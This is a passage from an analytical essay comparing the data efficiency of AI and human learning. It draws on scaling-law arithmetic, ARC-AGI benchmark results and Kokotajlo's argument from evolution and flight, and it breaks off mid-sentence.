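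The clearest remaining gap is in learning new tasks. Frank notes that a child who has heard little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM entries by giving them tasks in a prompt, but models trained on so little text did not learn reliably in context. They cite evidence that the circuits for this kind of learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times Patel's estimate for a whole childhood, and 300 to 600 times what a five-year-old in a quiet home has heard. The ability only begins to appear at that point, and nobody has measured how much more text a model needs before it can learn a board game as a child does.

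## The argument that inefficient learning limits capability

Several writers think that inefficient learning will limit AI more than energy use will, because developers can buy more electricity but not data that nobody recorded. Some add that a system that learns inefficiently will fail when circumstances change, however much data it started with.

### The case for a limit

Lake and colleagues argue that people learn more from a single example than neural networks do. A person who sees one unfamiliar handwritten character can recognise it in other people's handwriting, break it into strokes and make up new characters in the same style. The standard digit-recognition test for neural networks supplies 6,000 examples of each digit, and a network that passes it has learned only to classify images.

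Their other example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's 2015 program DQN trained for about 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the score that a professional gamer achieved after about two hours of practice. Improved versions reached up to 96% of the professional's score, but they also needed long training. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible or beating a friend by only a little, whereas DQN would need retraining. Lake and colleagues suggest that people build a model of how the game works and use it to plan, while DQN learns only which action to take for each screen image.

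In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) make the stronger claim that the way language models learn leaves them with "ineradicable" defects. They argue that a young child can develop a grammar from very little data because human genes restrict which languages a person can learn. Language models, in their view, lack this restriction and so learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. They think such a system can describe and predict but not explain, because explaining why an apple fell requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. For example, they expected a model to misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", but they report no test of it.

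Sutskever is more concerned with how narrowly models learn. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described two competitive programming students. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours, also does very well, and is likely to have the better career. He said models are like the first student but practise even more. He thinks this may explain why a model that passes hard tests can respond to a request to fix a bug by introducing a second bug, and later bring back the first.

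A 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below one in 1,000. It mainly argues that a skill includes the ability to adapt when the task changes. Its example is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. Some leading players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few opponents there played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. The essay also lists skills that leave few records. Therapists rarely record their sessions, negotiators meet behind closed doors, and some factory tools appear in no videos. A system that needs 1,000 times as much data as a person might never get enough examples of such work.

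Patel draws the milder conclusion that models probably have not become much better at learning in the past few years, and that developers improved them mainly with more and better data. As evidence, he cites a finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks this short gap suggests that data matters more than methods, because a competitor can easily train on another model's outputs but cannot easily copy its developer's methods.

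These writers raise two different problems. The first is a shortage of useful data, which is the data version of the budget argument, and a new source of data would solve it. The second is an inability to handle novelty, which is a missing-mechanism argument. No amount of data would solve this problem, because a truly new situation is not in the data. Both arguments hold only if a gap in learning efficiency remains after a fair comparison and larger models cannot close it.

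### Does a gap remain after a fair comparison?

A reviewer told Lake and colleagues that their comparison was unfair, since people come to Frostbite with years of experience and DQN starts from nothing. They agreed and replied that this was their point, because people never start from scratch and machines that learn like people would have to use prior knowledge in the same way. This is a good answer, but it changes what the gap is evidence of. If people learn quickly because of what they already know, a system that first acquires broad knowledge might learn quickly too. Language models now acquire at least some of that knowledge by training on general text before they learn particular skills.

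Sutskever argues in his interview with Patel that priors are not the whole explanation. Evolution may have given people excellent priors for sight and movement, because their ancestors needed both for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have provided priors for them, and people still learn them reliably from little data. He concludes that people may have a better learning method. This argument counts against priors specific to mathematics or programming, but it is weaker against general priors, such as expecting events to have causes, which people might reuse in any subject.

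Patel's evidence is that developers pay hundreds of experts to teach each new skill, even to a model already trained on general text. But a model might be able to learn the skill with less teaching than developers pay for. The experts also have to cover the practices of thousands of employers, while a new employee has to learn only one employer's.

Han and McClelland's experiment with invented facts, which did hold the material constant, found that fine-tuned models needed only a few times as many repetitions as people. Together with Patel's evidence, this suggests that a gap remains after general training, but it could range from a few-fold to many thousand-fold depending on the skill.

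### Can larger models close the gap?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has far more synapses than any model has parameters, so models may learn slowly only because they are small. Patel responds to this possibility with a scaling law, and a little algebra is enough to check his answer.

The law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built using its results:

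*L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b*

*L* is the model's error in predicting the next token, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra error from the limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra error from the limited data. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

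A compute-optimal model is one whose developer has divided a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the way that gives the lowest error. The law implies how much less data an infinitely large model would need to match it:

1. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so with computation fixed, a model that is 1% larger must learn from about 1% less data.
2. Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by about *a*% of its value. Using 1% less data raises the data term by about *b*% of its value. At the best division these changes cancel, so *a* × *A/N^a* = *b* × *B/D^b*.
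3. The size term is therefore *b/a* times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + *b/a*) × *B/D^b*.
4. An infinitely large model has no size term. If it reaches the same error with *D′* tokens, then *B/D′^b* = (1 + *b/a*) × *B/D^b*.
5. Rearranging gives the saving in data:

*D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)*

The original constants are *a* = 0.3392 and *b* = 0.2849, which give a saving of about 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that these constants fitted them poorly, because the original team's fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658, which lower the saving to about 7, so Patel's figure of roughly ten is slightly high.

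Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected law, an infinitely large model would need about 200 billion tokens to match it, which is 1,000 times the 200 million that Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. With only 200 million tokens, the infinitely large model would do no better than a compute-optimal model with about 50 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens. Patel infers that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

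The factor of seven applies only to compute-optimal models. Developers often train smaller models on extra data because small models are cheaper to run, and increasing the size of these models would reduce the data needed by a larger factor. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same law, an infinitely large model could match it with about 170 times less data. That would still be about 90 billion tokens, or 450 times a person's total.

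An infinite model is also an extreme extrapolation. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four real sets of training runs and found that formulas fitting the results at least as well as the standard fit could differ by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation they predicted for reaching a given error. But the saving here depends only on the exponents. If *a* and *b* were equal, both would have to be about 0.1, instead of about 0.35, for the saving to reach a factor of 1,000. The saving could, however, be smaller than the law predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very little data per parameter because the errors were unexpectedly high, so an enormous model with little data might do worse than predicted.

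The law also leaves out what a model gains by rereading, because Hoffmann and colleagues used less than one full pass over their text in every run. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) describes a later version of the law that covers repeated text. According to the LessWrong essay that corrected LeCun's figures, four passes over the same text work almost as well as four times as much new text. Even if rereading multiplied the sevenfold saving by a full factor of four, the total saving would be only 28-fold.

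The law also describes just one kind of neural network, transformers that predict one token at a time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps, and found similar exponents. So changing how a model produces text does not necessarily change the curve. But diffusion is only one alternative, and an untried learning method could have very different exponents.

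Finally, the law describes error at predicting text, a task on which people do worse than even the language models of 2022. It can show how a model compares with a larger one, but not how much data a model needs to match a person's understanding. An ability such as in-context learning might also improve sharply once the error falls below some level. Patel's calculation is strong evidence that size alone will not make present methods learn from text as efficiently as people do. It does not establish a limit on what those methods can achieve with more data, or what new methods can achieve with the same data.

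### Priors, small models and missing world models

The 2026 LessWrong essay accepts that better learning methods exist but denies that the gap shows a major missing ingredient. It attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons, to AI models being much smaller than brains, and to the lack of a world model, which is a learned simulation of how an environment responds to actions. Brains probably use one. A system with a good world model can practise in the simulation and so learn more from each real attempt.

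The best evidence for this comes from video games. EfficientZero V2, a program that plans with a learned world model, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. DQN had needed 924 hours per game, so most of the gap on those 15 games was not a lasting feature of neural networks. Yet people still beat every program in the comparison on nine games, including Frostbite. The essay argues that this is because such games require long plans or systematic exploration, and people bring useful knowledge about both.

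Size explains less of the gap in learning efficiency than the essay suggests. The essay estimates that the brain has about 15 times as many synapses as one of the largest models has parameters. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model 15 times larger than a compute-optimal one would still need about a quarter as much data. Size could matter much more for a small network, such as one that has to fit on a car's computer.

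Steven Byrnes disputes the essay, arguing that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, someone would have used it, because that would be far easier than what self-driving car companies have done. The essay's author concedes that a few ideas are missing, but also thinks that a network trained this way would be too large for a car. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this, and two years is still far more practice than a teenager needs.

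Byrnes also thinks simulated practice should be included in the count. The board-game program AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would count such games even if a later program could learn the rules from a few real games and do the rest in simulation. His reason is that people who imagine a game stop paying attention to their surroundings, so their mental practice takes the place of other experience. He is right when the question is whether machines learn as well as people, but simulated practice is still a way around a shortage of data, because only real examples are scarce.

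Both sides agree that current systems lack something. The essay predicts that developers will supply it with fairly familiar components that use more computation. Byrnes expects a very different method, one that could train a human-level system on a single gaming chip. The Effective Altruism Forum essay concludes from the same uncertainty that AGI is far away. A missing method is a reason to expect a delay, but because nobody knows what the method is, the efficiency gap is weak evidence of how long the delay will last.

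### Can developers manufacture the data?

Developers already make a lot of training data with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Patel sees this as turning computation into data, because it produces good solutions that nobody had written down.

The method needs some initial successes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, then 10,000 attempts will produce about ten correct solutions to learn from. If it succeeds once in a billion, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce none. Patel says this is why developers still pay experts for demonstrations, which raise the success rate enough for practice to begin. Once the model has learned from its first successes, it may be able to solve problems that were slightly too hard before, so a few demonstrations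 can lead to a large amount of new data.

Reinforcement learning is also slow. In its simplest form, Sutskever told Patel, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and that one score is the training signal for every step. He expects value functions to help by estimating partway through whether an attempt is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He thinks this would speed up training but not fix the deeper problem of poor generalisation.

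Developers can also have models write training text. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) argues that a model can produce more examples of a form, such as summaries or questions with answers, but cannot supply the facts in them, which have to keep coming from people. This holds for facts about the world, such as a drug's side effects or a company's unwritten rules. It applies less to mathematics, where a new theorem follows from axioms the model already has, or to programming, where running the code shows whether it works.

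Whether data runs out therefore depends on the subject. If a computer can check answers cheaply, developers can produce practice material for as long as they can pay for the computation. Psychotherapy has neither plentiful records nor a quick test of success, so the budget argument is much stronger there. But a system that works with patients or machines can also get new facts by recording the results of its own actions, although this takes time and often requires permission.

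### Does valuable work require fast learning?

Even if models never learn as efficiently as people, they may not need to. Patel observes that a person who had to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent developer would never be worth training. The person would die before finishing, and even one who finished could work on only one project at a time. A company, however, trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

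Inefficient learning is a minor expense for skills that people use often, but a serious obstacle for skills they rarely use. Suppose, using invented figures, that teaching a model one skill takes 300 experts a year and each expert costs $200,000. The total is $60 million, excluding computing. If customers then use the skill 60 million times, the teaching adds $1 to each use. If they use it only 1,000 times, it adds $60,000.

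Copies can also share the work of gathering experience. If a person needs six months to learn a job and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience, one copy would take 500 years. Ten thousand copies would collect that much in 18 days. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a model whose copies learned every job at once and combined their knowledge would in effect become superintelligent. This would require a reliable way to combine what the copies learn. The jobs would also have to be similar enough for one copy's experience to help another, and stay the same long enough for the lessons to be useful.

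Neither form of sharing helps with a problem that comes up only once. The main reply is that a model can learn about such a problem in context. In Han and McClelland's experiment, in-context learning was faster than human learning, though less thorough. The knowledge is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it as notes and puts them into a later prompt. Notes may be enough for a task with a good manual, but they are a poorer substitute for the judgement that an employee develops over months and could not easily write down.

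How much work is of this second kind depends more on the jobs than on AI. In June 2026, Patel thought some office jobs were predictable enough to automate, but others, including software engineering, involved unfamiliar problems every day. He was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028. By November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

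According to Patel's essay, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. The Effective Altruism Forum essay rejects this kind of plan because it considers research one of the least predictable jobs, and therefore one of the worst for a slow learner. But much AI research, unlike therapy and negotiation, produces results that a computer can check. An experiment on learning efficiency produces a number, for example, so a model can practise on many such experiments. Choosing which experiments are worth running is harder to score, and a model that generalises poorly may choose badly. Still, inefficient systems would have to find an efficient learning method only once, because developers could then use it to train every later system.

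## Whether intelligence means learning efficiently

A person who plays chess at a high level is almost certainly intelligent, but a chess program need not be. Chollet attributes the difference to how each acquired its skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn, which would work on other subjects too. A program's skill can instead come from its programmers' intelligence. Chollet argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system any level of skill, so skill alone is weak evidence of how the system would handle something new.

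His definition therefore takes account of what a system started with and what it learned from. For one task, a simplified version is:

*score = skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)*

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a full solution that the training examples don't provide. If the examples cover every case, both the difficulty and the score are zero. Experience means only the new, relevant information that the system takes in during training. The full definition averages such scores over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs. No procedure can calculate those lengths in general, so nobody can compute the formula directly, though it can guide the design of tests.

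Because only relevant information counts as experience, most of the 30 trillion words a language model has read would not count when it learns a new card game. Comparing the total number of words that models and children take in therefore does not give the ratio needed for this definition, and nobody has measured that ratio.

### Definitions based on achievement

In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 published definitions of intelligence into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple ones. An agent loses points while it learns an unfamiliar environment, so faster learning raises its score. But the agent can start with any amount of knowledge, from any source, without a penalty.

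*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Some imaginary cases support that view, because neither definition gives a satisfying answer in all of them.

A giant table that listed the best response to every situation its user could meet would be extremely intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, but not at all intelligent by Chollet's, because it learns nothing. Chollet says much the same of a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible position. Most people would probably agree with him, but such a table could exist only for very simple problems. A grid of 900 cells in ten colours, the largest size in Chollet's puzzles, can take 10⁹⁰⁰ forms, and the observable universe has only about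 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any physical system that does well in a very wide range of situations must therefore work out its answers from something far smaller than the table, so its success is good evidence that it has some ability to generalise.

Patel imagines a programmer who has to read all of GitHub before becoming competent. If this person could finish, they might program as well as a colleague who had trained for two years. By Chollet's definition, the colleague is still far more intelligent, and the difference would show if their employer adopted a new programming language with little published code.

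Suppose a girl learns everything in a tenth of the usual time but dies at eight. By Chollet's definition, she was more intelligent than almost everyone, although she achieved little. Ranking her intelligence by her achievements seems wrong. Someone who prefers an achievement-based definition can reply that it covers what she could have done in a full life, but that already means judging her by how well she learned.

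Finally, a slow learner might need 1,000 hours of practice where a person needs one, but have a million copies that pool their experience. Together the copies would collect 1,000 hours in 3.6 seconds. They would be no more intelligent than one copy by Chollet's definition, because it counts their total experience, but their speed would matter more to a person competing with them for work.

Copies of an AI that pool their experience can do any task they have practised enough, but pooling gives them no practice at a one-off task, such as repairing a unique machine that has broken in a new way. Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency therefore implies a limit on what AI can do only if such tasks cannot be prepared for, even indirectly. A doctor who meets an unknown disease has prepared for it indirectly by studying physiology.

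### Puzzles that nobody can practise

Chollet designed a test of this kind in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and official scores come from puzzles that developers have not seen. The puzzles require no language or facts, only "core knowledge" that children have by about age four, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting.

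Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules or steps in each puzzle. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

The human baselines are less impressive than they may sound. Two people tried the hidden version 1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, but members of the public average about 65% on a set of public puzzles. For version 2, the foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the puzzles. This means that at least two of the up to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, not that any one person solved them all.

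Language models did badly on version 1 until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The higher score cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88% for 67 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The cost of matching o3's higher score had fallen several thousand-fold in about a year and a half.

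Costs on version 2 also fell. In late 2025, a program built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% for $31 per puzzle. Opus 4.8 later scored 72% for $2.74. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2.

Some of this progress probably came from preparation. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' exact number-to-colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. If so, the models were very familiar with this kind of puzzle even though the rules in the hidden puzzles were new to them, and high scores on the first two versions are weak evidence of efficient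 learning.

The ARC Prize results show how quickly a judgement about efficiency can go out of date. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reaching the accuracy needed for the grand prize was only an engineering problem, but that reaching the required efficiency still depended on new science. Entrants face strict limits on computation, and the best had scored 24% on version 2 by then. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% threshold that December, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

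### Counting moves in version 3

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games wait for each move, so fast reactions don't help. They contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

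The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI system takes:

*level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²*

The human number is roughly the median action count among people who completed the level. If it is 10, an AI system that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and credit for beating people is capped. Reasoning between moves is not counted. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a system needs, but not how much computation it uses or how much it learned beforehand.

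At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The best models of the autumn scored far higher, but their results depended heavily on what information they could retain. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second setup, the "provider adapter", also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next.

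| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the setup affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, the model still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none". News reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard setup. That comparison was unfair and exaggerated the improvement. But the adapter seems the better test of how efficiently a model learns, because it lets the model remember its reasoning from one move to the next, as people do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on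 the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar complaint about the standard setup, which discarded Sol's reasoning between moves.

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. A person paid $50 an hour would cost about $17 for 20 minutes, which is enough time for most individual games. Despite using fewer actions, the model cost about 20 times as much as a person.

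This result weakens the case that the definitional argument implies a limit on what AI can do. One can still call AI systems less intelligent than people if the relevant part of their enormous training counts as experience. But even after such inefficient training, some systems have now learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

The games may be more familiar to the models than the foundation intended. It published 25 of them in March, and developers could have trained models on thousands of imitations. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so such practice would help less, but it would still help. The games are also short, so a system that can master one in 20 minutes of human playing time might still fail to learn a job over six months. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

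### Do the puzzles favour human eyes?

Critics object that the puzzles reward people for how they see. A person sees shapes, symmetry and movement in a grid without effort, while a language model may receive the same grid as rows of numbers. Dubey and colleagues found that people rely heavily on such visual cues by hiding them in a video game. If a model fails because it misreads a large grid, its score is weak evidence of how well it learns.

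Chollet tried to match the priors as closely as possible to those people are born with, so that the comparison would be fair, and he presents the test as a measure of human-like intelligence only. An efficient learner with very different priors could therefore fail it. A program by Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, suggests how much suitable priors can contribute. It uses a search guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge, with no neural network, and solves 13% of the public version 2 puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each.

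*ARC-AGI-3* replies that models could read the games well enough. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on its own and 97.1% with software that supplied a strategy, so perception was not the obstacle. In another game it scored zero both ways, so perception may or may not have been the obstacle. In any case, the objection was a reason to discount low scores, and it has little force against the high scores of late 2026, which models achieved despite any such disadvantage.

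Several researchers have tested Chollet's definition more strictly by training small networks from scratch on the puzzles alone, without the trillions of words that language models learn from. One network with 76,000 parameters learned each puzzle separately and solved 20% of a version 1 set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming chip. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a network that scored 44% on version 1 after an hour and a half of training, but only 7% on version 2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network of 76 million parameters trained from scratch had scored about 36% on version 2. These scores are well below those of the large models, but they don't show that the networks learn worse than people, because the networks started with far less knowledge than a child has. Vakde argues that the puzzles remain an unsolved test of data efficiency for anyone who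 doesn't use language models, large amounts of artificial training data or built-in human assumptions.

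## What the brain's efficiency does and does not show

People who expect AI to hit a limit often treat the brain's efficiency as a sign that intelligence is hard to build. Kokotajlo thinks it is almost no evidence of that, because evolution would have made brains efficient even if intelligence were easy to build. Others take the brain's efficiency as proof that AI could become far more efficient than it is.

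### Why evolution would have made brains efficient anyway

In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo supposes that human-level AI requires only a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long. Even then, he argues, "my brain would still look the way it does". A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, make its owner less mobile and be harder to fit through the birth canal. Ten times as much training would mean a much longer childhood, with more chances to be eaten before having children. Evolution could produce clever wiring more easily, because it was already trying out millions of individuals over millions of generations. It would therefore have favoured a small brain that learned quickly, even if a big, crude one could have done the same things.

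He adds that some of the brain's complexity may have little to do with ability. An intelligent animal with no instincts might have no interest in reproducing, so evolution would have selected for drives as well as skills.

The brain's efficiency is weak evidence that AI is hard to build if we would probably find efficient brains either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives even odds to AI being easy or hard to build. Suppose also that the chance of finding efficient brains is 95% if AI is easy to build and 99% if it is hard. Finding them then raises the probability that AI is hard to build only from 50% to about 51%.

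The argument deals only with the brain's side of the efficiency gap. Evolution's constraints don't explain why AI is inefficient. If researchers try for decades to make networks learn from less data and fail, that is some evidence that the problem is hard.

Kokotajlo therefore sets two conditions for a sound argument from a property of the brain. The property must be one that is probably necessary for transformative AI, and one that researchers are unlikely to find fairly soon after networks surpass the brain in size and training time. The second condition is hard to meet because researchers with plenty of computation can search through designs automatically or settle for a cruder one, and they can also borrow ideas from biology.

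He then writes the best version he can of the argument from data efficiency:

1. Transformative AI would have to do jobs such as managing companies, leading armies and designing chips. Call-centre work and truck driving supply plenty of data, but automating them would not be transformative.
2. A slow learner would fail at the transformative jobs. By the time it had enough experience, the world would have changed, or it would have made many expensive mistakes.
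3. Researchers have tried for decades to match human data efficiency and have not succeeded.
4. Larger networks need less data, but the trend suggests that networks a few orders of magnitude larger would still need more than people do.
5. An automated search for a better design would probably take far more computation than that, because evolution's search was so long.
6. Transformative AI is therefore probably decades away.

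Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had chosen premises that sounded plausible without checking them, and he suspected that some were false. He also thought that someone in 1895 could have argued just as well that aircraft needed to be as energy-efficient as birds, or that nobody would soon learn to control one in the air. Both conclusions would have been wrong, because aircraft did not need that much efficiency and learning to control them was not hard enough to cause a long delay.

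The corrected Chinchilla law supports step 4, because it implies that making a model larger would, by itself, cut the data needed only about sevenfold. Step 3 has become weaker because EfficientZero V2 beat the human benchmark on most of the Atari games it was tested on, after two hours of play on each. Step 2 assumes that a system has to learn a job by doing it, but language models can also learn from notes in a prompt.

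### Testing the comparison with flight

Kokotajlo uses the aeroplane as a precedent because engineers built it without fully understanding how birds fly. In the late 1800s, people watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon without moving their wings, but few realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways. Engineers still lack a full theory of flapping flight.

He guessed that the key variable was an engine's power per kilogram, and had an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect figures for historical engines. The ratio improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle, with the Wright brothers' motor close to that level. Human muscle at its peak delivers only about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, so the first aeroplane engines may also have been the first to deliver much more power per kilogram than a person pedalling.

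The data have gaps. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many early engines, the figure for bird muscle comes from one species, and many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive rather than just its engine. Kokotajlo guesses that correcting this would roughly double the locomotives' power-to-weight ratios, which he thinks would not change the overall picture.

Engine power explains when flight became possible. To find out whether aeroplanes needed to be as efficient as birds, we have to compare their energy use. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) estimates how far two animals and nine machines can carry each kilogram of their own weight per joule. The table converts some of the middle estimates into energy per kilogram per kilometre.

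| Flyer | Joules to move 1 kg by 1 km | Multiple of the albatross |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 450 | 1 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1,600 | 4 |
| Airbus A320 | 2,100 | 5 |
| Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered aircraft | 3,100 | 7 |
| Monarch butterfly | 4,800 | 10 |
| Wright Flyer | 24,000 | 52 |

The Wright Flyer flew even though it used about 50 times as much energy per kilogram as an albatross, which is good evidence that a machine can gain an ability long before it gains an animal's efficiency. Kokotajlo also says that aeroplanes did not need "anywhere near" the energy efficiency of birds, which is truer of early aeroplanes than of modern airliners. By 1987, when the 747-400 appeared, the gap had narrowed to a factor of two to eight, and the airliner was more efficient than the butterfly.

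As with brains and AI, the size of the gap depends on the measure. Fernandez (2020) calculates that a 747 burns 10.77 kilograms of fuel per kilometre, which releases 474 million joules. An albatross uses about 4,200 joules per kilometre. Without the adjustment for weight, the 747 uses over 100,000 times as much energy. The monarch uses even less than the albatross. According to *Flights of wonder*, it can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry.

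AI Impacts considers its figures weak evidence about the best that nature or engineers could do. The sample is small, and neither evolution nor the engineers optimized only for energy efficiency. The figures also leave out the energy that albatrosses and butterflies take from the wind.

Kokotajlo also calls the precedent weak evidence, and asks for a wider study of inventions that have a counterpart in nature. Nuclear fusion would count against the precedent. Physicists know from the stars that fusion releases energy, and they know that the key variables are temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas, but decades of work have not produced a commercial fusion power station. Flight may also be an unusually easy problem, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once.

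Brute force may also help less than the comparison suggests. Kokotajlo argues that if engines were 100 times as powerful, a very simple aircraft would work, such as a U-shaped one with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. But a low centre of gravity does not steady a craft that hangs from rotors, so the pilot would still need a good way to control it, even with ample power to lift it. Similarly, more computation might improve prediction but leave some other part of intelligence unsolved.

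Fuel is another difference. Aeroplanes could fly despite wasting energy because petrol was plentiful and held a lot of energy per kilogram. AI can likewise draw on power stations, so the comparison works well for the energy gap. For the data gap, it works only in subjects where developers have a plentiful substitute for human experience, such as text or problems whose answers a computer can check.

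### Could one gaming chip train a human-level AI?

The headroom argument also starts from the brain, and concludes that AI has room to become more efficient. Byrnes (2025) gives one of its boldest versions in *Foom & Doom 1*. He guesses that a human-level AI working at human speed would need about one consumer gaming chip, both to run and to train from scratch. He thinks language models will never reach that level and expects a different learning method to replace them.

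He cites the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as evidence that a better method exists. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers of neurons. He regards it as a nearly uniform learning system that starts out with random settings. The design of the whole brain fits in a small genome, and humans had little time to evolve after their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with this one design, without further changes to it. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet found. He points out that simple ideas sometimes arrive late, as wheels on suitcases did, so this one could have been missed despite so much research.

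His estimate of the computation comes from his 2023 essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which adjusts Carlsmith's count of signals between neurons:

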